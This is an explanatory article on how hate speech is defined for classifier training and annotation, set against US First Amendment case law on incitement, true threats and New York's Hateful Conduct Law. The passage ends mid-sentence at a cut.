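# Defining hate speech for machine classification: US law, working definitions and free speech

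## How a definition becomes a label

A hate speech classifier is a program that takes a piece of text, usually a social media post, and returns either a yes-or-no answer or a score for how likely the text is to be hate speech. Platforms rely on classifiers because of the volume of posts. *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation* (Tonneau, Thurgood and colleagues, 2026) draws its samples from a snapshot of Twitter (now X) that contains 375 million public tweets from a single day in September 2022.

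Developers usually train a classifier on labeled examples instead of writing its rules by hand. They collect posts, have people (annotators) label each one as hateful or not, and use a training procedure to adjust the program until its outputs match those labels as closely as possible. The classifier therefore reproduces the annotators' understanding of "hate speech", which depends, or should depend, on a definition they were given.

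Broadly, hate speech is speech that attacks or demeans people because of a group characteristic, whether or not it is illegal. US law has no such category. The First Amendment lets governments punish hateful words only under narrow exceptions, chiefly incitement and true threats. It restrains only governments, as the Supreme Court affirmed in *Manhattan Community Access v. Halleck* (2019), so a private platform may set stricter rules for its own users.

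First Amendment law therefore gives a classifier's developers no definition to copy. They write or borrow a working definition, which they adopt for a practical task and which has no legal force of its own. Most working definitions are based on protected characteristics, which are traits, such as race or religion, that a law or policy lists as forbidden grounds for attacking people. The term is easy to confuse with protected speech, which the First Amendment bars US governments from punishing for its content. A post can attack people over a protected characteristic and still be protected speech.

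Five invented posts serve as running examples from here on. Group A stands for any group whose members share a protected characteristic.

- P1: "Group A people live off our money."
- P2: "Group A are vermin."
- P3: "Group A are vermin. Everyone go to their hostel now and burn it down."
- P4, a private message to a named member of Group A: "I am coming to your house tonight to kill you, like all your kind."
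- P5, by a member of Group A: "A man on the bus called us vermin today."

Definitions of hate speech disagree about these posts.

### From definition to guidelines

Bhandari (2023), in *On the Challenges of Building Datasets for Hate Speech Detection*, divides building a dataset into seven decisions: how to define hate, where to get the posts, which labels to offer, what to write in the guidelines, whom to hire as annotators, how to organise their work, and how to combine their answers. The choice of posts can undermine a good definition. Wang, Caines and Hutchings (2025), in *Web(er) of Hate*, surveyed 135 datasets and found that 73 used keyword searches to choose posts. A hateful post that contains none of the keywords may never reach an annotator.

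Of those 135 datasets, 23 have no reported definition and 71 use one from earlier work. Reusing a definition is risky if the earlier work had a different purpose. In *Hate Speech Criteria*, Khurana, Vermeulen and colleagues (2022) point out that a platform trying to keep its users comfortable may want a broad definition, while a system that supports law enforcement should react only to clearly punishable posts. They list five matters to settle: which groups count as targets, whether socially dominant groups are among them, whether it matters who is speaking, what kind of reference to the group the text must contain, and what consequences the words might have. Leaving one of these open can be sensible, but each annotator then decides it in their own way.

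A difference of one clause in a definition can change a post's label. *To Jev or Not?* (2026), a test of moderation models, compares several datasets' definitions. Under the one for HateCheck, a collection of test posts for classifiers, abuse that doesn't target a protected group is not hate. The codebook behind *Joint Detection of Constructive Speech, Hate Speech and Agreement in Online Conversations* (2026), a dataset in English and Danish, typically counts demeaning insults as hateful whether they target a group or an individual. If somebody wrote "You are a worthless idiot" to a stranger, the correct label would be "not hateful" under the first definition and typically "hateful" under the second. Bäumler, Blöcher and colleagues (2025) warn in *A Survey of Machine Learning Models and Datasets for the Multi-label Classification* that the same label can have different meanings in different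 datasets.

Annotation guidelines turn the definition into written instructions for labelling each post, ideally with examples and decisions on difficult cases. How much they should leave to annotators' judgement depends on what the data is for. *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks* (Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues, 2021; NLP is natural language processing) distinguishes two approaches. In prescriptive annotation, all annotators apply the same rule and set aside their own opinions. In descriptive annotation, each annotator gives a personal view, so the dataset works like a survey. A platform needs prescriptive labels to enforce its policy, while a researcher studying how views of hatefulness vary needs descriptive labels from many annotators per post. The paper mainly criticises datasets built without choosing either approach, because their labels reflect neither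 one consistently applied rule nor an interpretable range of opinion.

### Annotators and their agreement

If several people label the same posts, their agreement gives a rough check on the process. Raw percentages flatter the annotators, though, because most posts are harmless and it is easy to agree on those. Take 100 posts and two annotators who each mark 10 as hateful. They agree on 6 hateful posts and 86 harmless ones, and split over the remaining 8, so observed agreement is 0.92. Two people who each marked 10 posts at random would also agree most of the time. Both would pick "hateful" with probability 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01 and "harmless" with probability 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, for a chance agreement of 0.82. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

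kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement) = (0.92 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) ≈ 0.56

Perfect agreement gives 1, and agreement no better than chance gives 0. Fleiss' kappa extends the idea to three or more annotators.

In their Twitter study, Tonneau and colleagues took a prescriptive approach, using the platform's own Hateful Conduct policy as their definition. Three trained native speakers labelled each tweet as hate (inciting violence against a protected group or directly attacking it), offensive (abusive or profane, with no protected group as target) or neutral, and the researchers used hidden test items to detect inattention. Fleiss' kappa was 0.50, which the researchers call moderate. The annotators also marked scams. Raw agreement on these was above 97%, but kappa averaged only 0.25 across languages, partly because scams are so rare.

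The meaning of a low kappa depends on the annotation approach. Descriptive annotation sets out to learn how people's judgments differ, so a low kappa may simply reflect those differences. Under prescriptive annotation, Röttger and colleagues describe disagreement as a call to action, because either an annotator misapplied the guidelines or the guidelines were inadequate. It is hard to tell which, since annotators normally record only the label. *Let Guidelines Guide You* (2024) stresses that this loses the link between a post and the guideline behind its label. *Digital Guardians* (2025) did find clear mistakes in a dataset of German newspaper comments, where some labels contradicted the dataset's own rules.

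Vague definitions lead to inconsistent labels because words like "demean" or "insult" have no fixed threshold, so each annotator supplies one. *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (2026), a comparison of human and machine annotators, identifies another unclear boundary, between hostility toward a group and criticism of a policy. If 60% of all available annotators would call a borderline post hateful, a majority vote of three picked at random will label it "hateful" about 65% of the time and "not hateful" about 35% of the time, depending only on who was picked. This variation is called label noise, and there are signs of it in real data. Khurana and colleagues cite audits of one widely used dataset in which identical retweets carry different labels.

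### From many labels to one

Most training methods require a single label per post. Of the datasets in the survey by Wang and colleagues, 48 resolve disagreements by simple majority, 27 use extra annotators, and 9 discard disputed posts, so a classifier trained on one of those 9 gets no examples of the hard cases. The Twitter study used a majority vote, but its first author then reviewed every tweet that even one annotator had marked as hateful. This makes the labels more consistent, but it also means that one person made the final decision about what counted as hate, based on their own reading of the policy.

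Majority voting hides how close the vote was. A post that all three annotators called hateful gets the same training label as a post that only two of them called hateful. Averaging keeps more of this information. Bhandari explains that Google's Perspective API, a commercial scoring tool, uses the share of annotators who found a post toxic as its label, so a post that 3 of 10 people find toxic enters training with the value 0.3.

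*Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (Muhumuza, Ezra and Amiyo, 2026) re-examines the individual votes in HateXplain, a dataset of 20,148 posts in which three crowdworkers labelled each post as hate speech, offensive or normal. The annotators disagreed on 48.7% of the training posts. In 42.6% of the disputed test posts, they were split only between "hate speech" and "offensive".

HateXplain allows a partial check on whether the annotators were just careless, because they also highlighted the words that justified their choice. For 58% of the annotator pairs who gave different labels to those hateful-or-offensive posts, more than half of the words highlighted by either annotator were highlighted by both, and some pairs highlighted exactly the same words. They apparently saw the same evidence and drew the line in different places. Muhumuza and colleagues concede that, with three annotators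 per post, nobody can rule out that some of the disagreements are mistakes. Outsiders also can't check what threshold the annotators were supposed to use, since HateXplain's instructions are unpublished, according to *To Jev or Not?*.

A classifier trained on the majority labels got about 80% of the undisputed test posts right and about 58% of the disputed ones. Some of that drop was unavoidable, because the label counted as correct on a disputed post often won by only two votes to one. More worryingly, the classifier's confidence averaged 0.71 on the hateful-or-offensive posts it got wrong. Training on vote shares instead barely changed accuracy on disputed posts. Modelling each annotator separately made the classifier less confident in its errors but slightly less accurate on disputed posts. The contested judgments were already in the data before any of the three methods was applied.

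### From score to decision

The finished classifier gives each new post a score, and somebody has to pick a threshold above which the platform acts. Precision is the share of flagged posts that are hateful, and recall is the share of hateful posts that are flagged. Lowering the threshold usually raises recall and lowers precision.

The trade-off between precision and recall is severe because hateful tweets are rare. Tonneau and colleagues estimate that 0.29% of tweets were hateful, averaged over eight languages. At that rate, 100,000 tweets contain 290 hateful ones. A hypothetical classifier that catches 80% of them and wrongly flags 1% of the rest would flag 232 hateful tweets and 997 others, for a precision of about 19%. For the real classifiers in the study, no threshold gave both high precision and high recall in any of the languages.

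Many of the false alarms come from the definition. Among the 0.5% of tweets with the highest scores, an average of 38% were offensive but did not target a protected group. Those are errors under Twitter's policy, but many of them would be correct under a codebook that counts insults to individuals, and the same program would then have higher precision. Large language models have a similar problem, even though a developer can put a definition in the prompt instead of training the model on labelled posts. The study tested this with OpenAI's GPT-5.1, since superseded, and got high recall only with very low precision. But the prompt also asked the model to count "subtle or implicit negativity" toward a group, which is broader than directly attacking one, so the mismatch may account for some of the false alarms. *xList-Hate* (2026) attributes classifiers' poor performance on datasets other than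 their own to differing definitions and guidelines, along with shortcuts that work on only one dataset.

Narrow wording causes errors that are harder to detect. Khurana and colleagues give the example of Belgian criminal law, which treats language as a basis for a protected group, while Dutch law does not. Annotators who follow a list without language on it will all mark attacks on speakers of a minority language as not hateful, so kappa will be high. The classifier then learns to let such posts through, but recall can still be high because it counts only posts labelled hateful. Say 100 posts attack people for belonging to some group, the list covers the groups in 70 of them, and the classifier flags 63 of those. Its reported recall is 90%, although 37 of the 100 attacks go unflagged. Bäumler and colleagues prefer an open-ended list of groups partly for this reason, since new targets emerge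 over time. But annotators must then judge for themselves what counts as a group, which brings back some of the noise.

A platform can send the highest-scoring posts to human reviewers and let them decide. The classifiers in the Twitter study were poor at deciding whether a tweet was hateful, but they ranked tweets reasonably well, with about half of the hateful tweets in the top 3.2% of scores. Human reviewers also work from a written policy. In the study's simulation, three reviewers assessed each post because the annotators had agreed only moderately about what the policy covered.

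## When US courts let hateful speech be punished

A US judge decides whether a post falls into one of the long-standing exceptions to the First Amendment, and does not need to decide whether it is hate speech. The majority opinion in the U.S. Supreme Court's *Counterman v. Colorado* (2023) lists four of these exceptions: incitement, defamation, obscenity and true threats. For each exception, a prosecutor (or, in a civil suit, the person suing) has to prove a specific set of facts, called elements, and the speaker wins if any element is missing.

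Hatred is not an element of any of these categories. A judge looks mainly at what the speaker was using the words to do and what was likely to happen next, whereas an annotator applying most working definitions looks at what a post says about a group.

### Incitement

The modern test comes from the Supreme Court's decision in *Brandenburg v. Ohio* (1969). Clarence Brandenburg, a Ku Klux Klan leader, invited a Cincinnati television reporter to a rally on a farm. The reporter's film showed 12 hooded figures, some of them armed, burning a cross and insulting Black people and Jews. In a speech, Brandenburg said that if the president, Congress and the Supreme Court kept suppressing white people, "there might have to be some revengeance taken". Ohio convicted him under a 1919 law against advocating crime or violence as a means of political reform, fined him $1,000 and sentenced him to one to ten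 years in prison.

The Supreme Court reversed the conviction. It held that a state may punish advocacy of force or lawbreaking only when the speaker's words are "directed to inciting or producing imminent lawless action" and will probably bring that action about. The justices struck down the Ohio law because neither its text nor the trial judge's instructions distinguished advocacy from incitement, and they did not go through Brandenburg's speech line by line. They also overruled *Whitney v. California*, a 1927 decision that had upheld a very similar law.

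Later decisions describe "directed to" as a matter of intent, which the *Counterman* majority takes to mean purpose or knowledge. The speaker must either want the lawless action to happen or be practically certain that it will. Someone whose careless words set off a riot has not incited it in this sense.

The lawless action must also be imminent. The Court has never said how many hours or days that allows, but the "revengeance" Brandenburg spoke of had no date or particular target. He also announced a march on Congress for the Fourth of July, but that did not urge anyone to commit a crime.

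Finally, the action has to be likely. This depends more on the circumstances than on the words, so a sentence that is incitement in front of an armed crowd may be protected speech in an empty room. Only the participants and the news crew were present at Brandenburg's rally.

Two later cases show how much speech can fail this test. In *Hess v. Indiana* (1973), police had just cleared 100 to 150 antiwar demonstrators from a street at Indiana University. Gregory Hess, standing by the kerb, said loudly either "We'll take the fucking street later" or "We'll take the fucking street again", and the sheriff arrested him. The Indiana courts found that Hess meant to incite more lawlessness and was likely to succeed. The Supreme Court disagreed, saying that Hess had at worst advocated illegal action "at some indefinite future time" and that the evidence showed he was not addressing any person or group.

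That evidence came from two bystanders, who testified that Hess did not seem to be urging the crowd back into the street and was no louder than the people around him. In a dissent available on FindLaw, Justice Rehnquist and two colleagues argued that a loud remark made while facing a crowd could well be an exhortation, that "later" could mean almost immediately, and that the trial court had been free to disbelieve the bystanders. The judges disagreed about a six-word sentence even with testimony about the speaker's tone and which way he was facing. An annotator who sees the same sentence as a post doesn't have that information.

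The Supreme Court's *NAACP v. Claiborne Hardware Co.* (1982) is a harder case because the language was much more violent. In 1966, Black residents of Claiborne County, Mississippi, began boycotting white merchants to press for desegregation and equal treatment. In 1969, Charles Evers, an official of the NAACP, a civil rights organisation, told a crowd of several hundred that if they were caught going into "racist stores", "we're gonna break your damn neck". The merchants sued, and the Mississippi courts held Evers, the NAACP and many others liable for lost business.

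The Supreme Court accepted that some listeners might have thought Evers was inviting violence or trying to make them fear it. It still held that the speeches were protected. They were mostly political appeals for unity, and the trial judge had found no violence after the 1969 speeches. Nearly all the dated violence from 1966 came weeks or months after Evers's first speech. The Court said there would have been "a substantial question" about his liability if violence had followed the speeches. Whether the speech was protected therefore depended partly on later events, which nobody labelling it on the day could have known.

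The opinion is less satisfying on whether Evers made a threat. "We're gonna break your damn neck" sounds like one, but the Court mostly treated the speeches as possible incitement. It noted that, apart from the speeches, there was no evidence that Evers had directly threatened anyone.

### True threats

A true threat is, in the Court's words, a "serious expression of an intent to commit an act of unlawful violence" against a person or group. The word "true" excludes jokes, exaggeration and anything else a listener would not take seriously in context.

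The standard example of exaggeration is *Watts v. United States* (1969). At a 1966 rally in Washington, Watts, an 18-year-old who had been called up for an army medical, said that he wasn't going and that if the army ever made him carry a rifle, the man he most wanted to "get in my sights" was President Lyndon B. Johnson. A jury convicted him of threatening the president, but the Supreme Court ordered an acquittal, calling the remark political hyperbole. The Court relied on three facts: he was speaking in a political debate, the threat depended on an event that he swore would never happen, and the listeners' reaction didn't suggest that they took it seriously. According to his lawyer, both Watts and the crowd had laughed.

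In a separate opinion, Justice Douglas described a 15th-century innkeeper who promised to make his son "heir to the Crown", the name of his inn. By Douglas's account, the innkeeper was hanged, drawn and quartered for imagining the king's death.

The definition of a true threat quoted above comes from the Supreme Court's *Virginia v. Black* (2003), which dealt with two cross-burning cases. Barry Black led a Klan rally in a field, with the landowner's permission, and at the end burned a cross 25 to 30 feet tall. Richard Elliott and Jonathan O'Mara tried to burn a cross in the yard of Elliott's Black neighbour, who had complained about gunfire from the Elliotts' property. Virginia prosecuted all three men under a law that made it a crime to burn a cross with intent to intimidate.

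The Court held that a state may ban cross burning done with intent to intimidate. Intimidation is a kind of true threat in which the speaker wants the victim to fear injury or death. The speaker need not plan to carry out the threat, because a ban on threats is meant partly to protect people from that fear.

But the Virginia law also let juries infer the intent from the burning cross alone, and the judge instructed Black's jury that it could do so. Eight of the nine justices agreed that Black's conviction could not stand. Justice O'Connor, writing for four of them, explained that a burning cross may be a threat, but it may also be a statement of ideology, a ritual among believers or a prop in a film. To tell which, a jury has to consider where the cross was burned, who was there and whose land it was. The instruction let the jury ignore that context, and she wrote that the First Amendment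 "does not permit such a shortcut". A classifier that treats a symbol or a phrase as proof of a threat ignores context in much the same way.

*Counterman* settled what mental state the speaker must have. Between 2014 and 2016, Billy Counterman sent hundreds of Facebook messages to a singer he had never met. She never replied, and whenever she blocked him he opened a new account. Some messages were angry ("You're not being good for human relations. Die."). Others, such as "Was that you in the white Jeep?", would look harmless in a dataset because a friend might ask the same thing, but they are frightening from a stranger whom the recipient has blocked several times. The singer stopped walking alone and cancelled some of her performances.

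Colorado's courts considered whether a reasonable person would find the messages threatening, and did not require the prosecution to prove anything about what Counterman understood. The Supreme Court held that this objective standard was not enough to punish a speaker. Whether a statement is a threat depends on what it conveys to the person receiving it, but the state must also show that the speaker was at least reckless.

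Under *Counterman*, purpose, knowledge or recklessness is enough fault for a threat to be punished, but negligence is not. P4, the private message from the five running examples ("I am coming to your house tonight to kill you, like all your kind"), shows how the four levels differ. The sender acts with purpose if they want the recipient to feel threatened, and with knowledge if they are practically certain that the recipient will. The sender is reckless if they are aware of a substantial risk that the message will come across as a threat of violence and send it anyway, and negligent if they fail to notice a risk that a reasonable person would have noticed.

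The Court required proof of the speaker's state of mind to limit what lawyers call the chilling effect. If people can go to prison because a jury finds their words threatening, regardless of what they understood, cautious people will avoid lawful speech that could be taken as a threat. The requirement gives some protection to speakers who misjudge how others will understand their words. The majority admitted that it also lets some people who frightened their victims escape punishment because nobody can prove what they were thinking.

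Justice Barrett, joined by Justice Thomas, would have kept the objective standard. Justice Sotomayor thought recklessness was enough for a stalking case like this one, which involved repeated unwanted contact. But she thought it was too low a standard for threat prosecutions in general, where a person can be convicted for a single statement. The Court sent the case back to Colorado without deciding whether Counterman had been reckless.

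### Telling threats from incitement

People often confuse true threats with incitement because both involve violence. The simplest way to tell them apart is by who is supposed to commit it. A speaker who makes a threat announces violence to the people who may suffer it, usually as something the speaker will do, while a speaker who incites violence urges an audience to commit it. That is why imminence matters only for incitement. "I will kill you next summer" can be a true threat, but "somebody should kill them next summer" is very unlikely to be incitement.

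The required state of mind also differs. The government has to prove intent to punish incitement, but only recklessness to punish threats. The *Counterman* majority explained that incitement is often "a hair's-breadth" from political advocacy. It added that the Court had failed in the early 20th century to protect dissenters who merely advocated lawbreaking. The majority thought speech close to the line on threats needed less protection because it is less often political.

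There is still some dispute about how far these rules reach. The federal appeals court in New Orleans let a police officer sue the organiser of a 2016 protest for negligence, after an unknown person threw an object that injured the officer. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case, *Mckesson v. Doe*, in April 2024. In a separate statement that does not bind other courts, Justice Sotomayor wrote that *Counterman*, decided days after the appeals court's ruling, had made clear that negligence is not enough to punish speech.

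Senior officials also confuse the categories. In September 2025, days after the conservative activist Charlie Kirk was killed, US Attorney General Pam Bondi distinguished free speech from hate speech on a podcast and said the Justice Department would go after people who targeted others with hate speech. Critics, including prominent conservative commentators, replied that US law has no hate speech exception. Bondi then narrowed her claim to hate speech that crosses the line into threats of violence.

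The narrower claim is right, but a true threat is punishable whether or not hate motivates it. Bondi also said in her clarification that you cannot call for someone's murder. Posting "somebody ought to kill him" is advocacy rather than a threat, so it is punishable only if it meets the *Brandenburg* test, and most such posts would probably fail that test on imminence or likelihood. Asking a particular person to commit the murder may be the separate crime of solicitation. If prosecutors could treat every call for violence as a threat, they would need to prove only recklessness, and much of the protection that *Brandenburg* gives to political speech would disappear.

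### Why hatefulness is not enough

The cases so far concern violence, but governments have also tried to act against expression because it is hateful, and the Supreme Court has repeatedly stopped them.

*R.A.V. v. City of St. Paul* (1992) arose after several teenagers burned a cross in a Black family's fenced yard. St. Paul, Minnesota, could have charged them with arson, but it instead charged one of them under an ordinance against displaying symbols likely to cause "anger, alarm, or resentment" over race, colour, creed, religion or gender. Minnesota's highest court tried to save the ordinance by reading it to cover only fighting words, roughly meaning face-to-face insults likely to provoke a violent reaction. The First Amendment does not protect such words.

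All nine justices found the ordinance unconstitutional, but for different reasons. Justice Scalia, writing for the majority, objected that it banned fighting words only on certain topics. A person could use them about someone's union membership, politics or homosexuality, but not about race or religion. The ordinance also favoured one side of an argument. Scalia wrote that a placard could insult all "anti-Catholic bigots" but not all "papists". He thought the city could ban fighting words in general, and that singling out some topics only let it show its special hostility to certain views.

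Justice White, joined by three others, would have struck down the ordinance simply because it also covered protected speech. He found Scalia's reasoning illogical, arguing that if the government may ban a whole category of speech because it is worthless, it should also be able to ban the worst part of that category. The Court partly answered him in *Virginia v. Black*, which held that a state may single out part of a category for the same reason that the whole category is punishable. Cross burning meant to intimidate is an especially frightening kind of threat, so Virginia could ban it separately, as long as the ban applied regardless of the victim's race, religion or politics.

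*R.A.V.* makes it hard to turn most working definitions of hate speech into law, because they center on a list of protected characteristics, the feature that made St. Paul's ordinance unconstitutional. A platform can ban "attacks on the basis of race or religion" in its rules, but a city ordinance that used the same wording to define a crime would have the same defect as St. Paul's.

The Court has been just as firm when the speech clearly harmed an individual. In *Snyder v. Phelps* (2011), members of the Westboro Baptist Church picketed near the funeral of a Marine killed in Iraq, with signs that included "Thank God for Dead Soldiers" and anti-gay slurs. A jury awarded the Marine's father, Albert Snyder, millions of dollars for emotional distress. A federal appeals court set the award aside, and the Supreme Court upheld that ruling eight to one. Chief Justice Roberts conceded that the picketing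 was hurtful and perhaps added little to public debate. But the picketers had spoken peacefully about public matters, on public property, and had followed police guidance. He also rejected the argument that mourners were a captive audience, because the picketers had stayed well away from the funeral, according to MTSU's encyclopedia entry *Snyder v. Phelps*. Justice Alito dissented, arguing that Snyder was a private person and that nobody has a First Amendment right to "brutalize" a grieving father, the ABA Journal reported.

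*Matal v. Tam* (2017) extended the principle beyond punishment. The government had refused to register the name of an Asian-American rock band, The Slants, as a trademark because a federal law barred marks that disparage people. The band's members had picked the name to reclaim a slur. All eight justices who took part held that the law was unconstitutional. Justice Alito wrote, in a part of his opinion that three others joined, that speech demeaning people for their race or religion is hateful, but that the US takes pride in protecting even "the thought that we hate". The decision plainly also rules out jailing somebody for using a name because it demeans a group.

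### Group libel and the other exceptions

One Supreme Court decision, *Beauharnais v. Illinois* (1952), did allow a state to punish hateful speech about a group. By five votes to four, the Court upheld the conviction of a white supremacist who had handed out leaflets in Chicago accusing Black people of crime and urging the city to keep them out of white neighbourhoods. Illinois's group libel law prohibited publications that portrayed a class of citizens of any race or religion as depraved or criminal. The majority reasoned that if a state may punish false and damaging statements about one person, it may also punish such statements about a group.

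The Court has never overruled *Beauharnais*, which in theory would support a law against P1 ("Group A people live off our money"), but few lawyers would rely on it. In 1964, *New York Times v. Sullivan* applied First Amendment limits to defamation law. In 1978, in a case about a planned Nazi march in Skokie, Illinois, a federal appeals court doubted that *Beauharnais* was still good law. Later rulings such as *R.A.V.* make a group libel law even harder to defend. The Supreme Court still occasionally cites *Beauharnais*, but for the general point that defamation is unprotected.

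The First Amendment has no hate speech exception, but hateful words can lead to liability in at least four ways besides incitement and threats.

The fighting words exception is the oldest, dating from 1942. It covers personal abuse that is "inherently likely to provoke violent reaction" when addressed to an ordinary person. It has become very weak, and the *Counterman* majority noted that the Court had not upheld a conviction under it in 80 years. The insult also has to be aimed at somebody, which is another reason Hess's remark didn't qualify. It is hard to see how a post to the general public could qualify, since no reader is close enough to attack the speaker.

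Defamation covers false statements of fact that damage someone's reputation. Public figures who sue must prove that the speaker knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was. Insults and opinions don't count. Claims about a large group generally don't count either, because no single member can show that the statement was about them.

Laws against discriminatory harassment apply mostly to workplaces and schools. An employer can be liable if racial or religious abuse becomes severe or frequent enough to make the workplace hostile, and similar rules cover schools that take federal money. A single remark is rarely enough for liability, which usually falls on the employer or school rather than the speaker.

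Hate crime laws can increase the penalty for a crime because of its motive, and courts may use the defendant's words to prove that motive, much as they may in any other trial. In *Wisconsin v. Mitchell* (1993), a group of young Black men had been discussing a scene from the film *Mississippi Burning* in which a white man beats a Black child. Todd Mitchell pointed to a white boy across the road and encouraged the others to attack him, and they did. A Wisconsin law raised the maximum sentence for the battery from two years to seven because Mitchell had chosen the victim for his race. The Supreme Court unanimously upheld the law. It distinguished *R.A.V.* because St. Paul had punished expression, while Wisconsin was punishing an assault.

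### The five posts under US law

The following table applies the two main tests to the running examples.

| Post | Incitement? | True threat? | Likely result |
|---|---|---|---|
| P1: "Group A people live off our money." | No. It urges no action. | No. It announces no violence. | Protected |
| P2: "Group A are vermin." | No. It urges no action. | No. It announces no violence. | Protected |
| P3: "Group A are vermin. Everyone go to their hostel now and burn it down." | Possibly. It urges an immediate crime, but intent and likelihood are unknown. | Possibly, if it reached the residents and conveyed that the speaker meant to take part. | Depends on facts outside the text |
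| P4: private message, "I am coming to your house tonight to kill you, like all your kind." | No. It urges nobody else to act. | Yes on its face, but a prosecutor must still prove recklessness. | Very probably punishable |
| P5: member of Group A, "A man on the bus called us vermin today." | No. It reports an insult. | No. It announces no violence. | Protected |

P3 is the hardest because the text alone can't show whether it is incitement. If a man posts it to four followers, all of them abroad, a fire is unlikely, so the post isn't incitement even if he wants one. If he sends the same words to a group chat whose members are standing outside the hostel with petrol, all the elements of incitement are probably present.

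P4 needs less context, because the target, the act and the speaker's role are all in the message, but the two people might still be friends quoting a film to each other. The next table shows which elements an annotator or a classifier might be able to identify from the words alone.

| Element | Can the text show it? | Where a court finds the rest |
|---|---|---|
| Incitement: the words urge a lawless act | Usually | The occasion, and any code or slang the audience shares |
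| Incitement: the speaker intends that act | No | Other messages, preparations, testimony |
| Incitement: the act is imminent | No, though "now" is a clue | When and where the audience received the words |
| Incitement: the act is likely | No | The audience's size, mood and distance from the target |
| True threat: the words convey violence against a person or group | Usually | Earlier messages between the two people |
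| True threat: the statement is serious | Partly | Their relationship, the setting, the listeners' reaction |
| True threat: the speaker was at least reckless | No | Earlier warnings or blocks, admissions |

A post's text is therefore more reliable for ruling out the two exceptions than for establishing them. P1, P2 and P5 neither urge nor announce anything, so they fail both tests almost regardless of who posted them, though even a bland sentence can be a threat in an unusual setting. The words of P3 and P4 can show at most that those posts deserve a closer look.

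The other kinds of liability also depend on facts outside these posts. P2 could contribute to a harassment claim if a supervisor said it to the same employee every morning. P1 could become defamation if it falsely accused a named neighbour of benefit fraud.

The hateful wording in P3 and P4 has little effect on whether they can be punished. P3 would still be a call to burn down a hostel without "Group A are vermin", and the *Brandenburg* analysis would hardly change. P4 would still be a death threat without "like all your kind", but a prosecutor could use that phrase at sentencing to show that the sender chose the victim for belonging to Group A.

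## US laws that define hate speech for online platforms

A state that can't punish hateful speech directly may still try to act through the platforms that carry it. New York and California have passed laws that require social media companies to disclose how they deal with hateful posts. Companies have challenged these laws under the First Amendment, because a government can violate it by compelling speech as well as by restricting it.

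### New York's Hateful Conduct Law

On 14 May 2022, a white gunman killed ten Black people at a supermarket in Buffalo, New York. He had found inspiration and practical advice online, and he livestreamed the attack on Twitch, which cut the stream two minutes after the violence began. At least one user had reported the stream. The state legislature responded with the Hateful Conduct Law, which took effect that December.

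Under the law, users engage in hateful conduct if they post in order to "vilify, humiliate, or incite violence against" a group because of any of ten protected characteristics, which range from race to gender expression. This definition resembles the working definitions that platforms and datasets use, and it is much broader than incitement and true threats. P2 ("Group A are vermin") almost certainly qualifies and P1 ("Group A people live off our money") may well qualify, although both are protected speech. P3, the call to burn down the hostel, also qualifies. P4, the death threat to one person, is the easiest of the five examples to prosecute, but it doesn't fit the definition neatly because the definition covers attacks on groups and doesn't mention threats.

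Posting P2 does not break this law, because the law's two duties fall on the networks. Each network must give users a clear and easily accessible way to report hateful conduct, and the tool must "allow" the network to reply to the person reporting. Each network must also publish a clear and concise policy that includes how it will respond to these reports. A network that knowingly fails to comply risks a civil penalty of up to $1,000 a day. Since a post can meet the statute's definition without breaking any law, an annotator who applied that definition would not be labeling posts as illegal.

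The law doesn't require networks to remove anything. A 2020 bill would have required them to remove or block "hate speech" within 24 hours of a complaint, but it never passed, according to the New York State Bar Association (NYSBA, 2026).

### The injunction and the appeal

Two days before the law took effect, three plaintiffs sued New York's attorney general, Letitia James, in federal court. They were the video platform Rumble, its subsidiary Locals, and Eugene Volokh, a law professor whose blog has open comments. Rumble's rules ban "grossly offensive" content, including racism and antisemitism, but they don't ban a post just because it vilifies or humiliates someone. If the law required a policy on hateful conduct as New York defines it, Rumble would have to take a position on a category that its rules don't use.

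In February 2023, Judge Andrew Carter issued a preliminary injunction, which stopped the state from enforcing the law while the case continued. He thought the law made networks endorse the state's message about hateful conduct. He also thought it could make users wary of lawful speech, even though it doesn't punish them, partly because "vilify" and "humiliate" are indefinite. Annotators have the same difficulty with such words. When the state appealed, Volokh welcomed the news in a post on his blog, The Volokh Conspiracy (*N.Y. AG Appeals, to Defend Law Mandating Posting of "Hateful Conduct" Policies*), because he expected to win and set a binding precedent.

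In *Volokh v. James* (2025), the Second Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers New York, left the injunction against the state's law in place without deciding whether the injunction was right. Two of the three judges concluded that the law was constitutional on one reading and unconstitutional on another.

The reading matters because judges apply different tests to different laws about speech. Strict scrutiny is the hardest to pass and requires the state to show a compelling interest and a law narrowly drawn to serve it. Intermediate scrutiny requires a substantial interest that the law directly advances without being overly restrictive. The most lenient test comes from *Zauderer* (1985), a Supreme Court case about advertising. It lets a state make a business disclose "purely factual and uncontroversial information" about its services, provided that the requirement is reasonably related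 to an interest such as preventing deception and isn't unduly burdensome. The Second Circuit had used the *Zauderer* test to uphold requirements for calorie counts on chain restaurants' menus and warnings that light bulbs contain mercury. The court had refused to apply the test to a New York City rule that made pregnancy centres, some of them opposed to abortion, state whether they provided abortions or referrals.

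Judge Robinson, writing for the majority, thought that a neutral duty to publish a moderation policy, whatever its content, was like the calorie rule and would be upheld. A network's policies might be controversial, she wrote, but "the fact that they are what they are is not". The state had conceded that Volokh could comply by announcing that he would respond to all complaints at his own discretion.

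Requiring networks to refer to or adopt the state's definition would be unconstitutional even under intermediate scrutiny. The definition covers a great deal of protected speech, since satire and political campaigning can both humiliate people. Networks would also have to organise and describe their moderation around categories the state had picked. New York said it wanted to inform users and prevent violence. A neutral duty would inform users with less interference. Robinson accepted that preventing violence was a substantial interest but found the law's connection to it "tenuous at best", because a network can comply by disclosing that it removes nothing.

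The objection to state-picked categories relies on the Supreme Court's *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), which concerned Florida and Texas laws limiting how platforms could moderate posts. The justices sent both cases back to the lower courts but explained that presenting a curated compilation of other people's speech is itself expressive activity. A platform that removes P2 under its own hate speech rule is therefore exercising a First Amendment right, much like a newspaper editor who rejects a letter. The same reasoning protects a platform that leaves P2 up. The Second Circuit heard argument in *Volokh* before *Moody* was decided, then asked both sides to address the new decision, according to FIRE's *Plaintiffs-Appellees’ Supplemental Letter Brief regarding NetChoice decision* (2024).

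Robinson admitted that the "most natural reading" of New York's law was the unconstitutional one. Judges try to avoid striking down a law if its words can reasonably bear another meaning, however, and state courts have the final say on what state laws mean. The majority therefore sent three questions to the New York Court of Appeals, which is the state's highest court:

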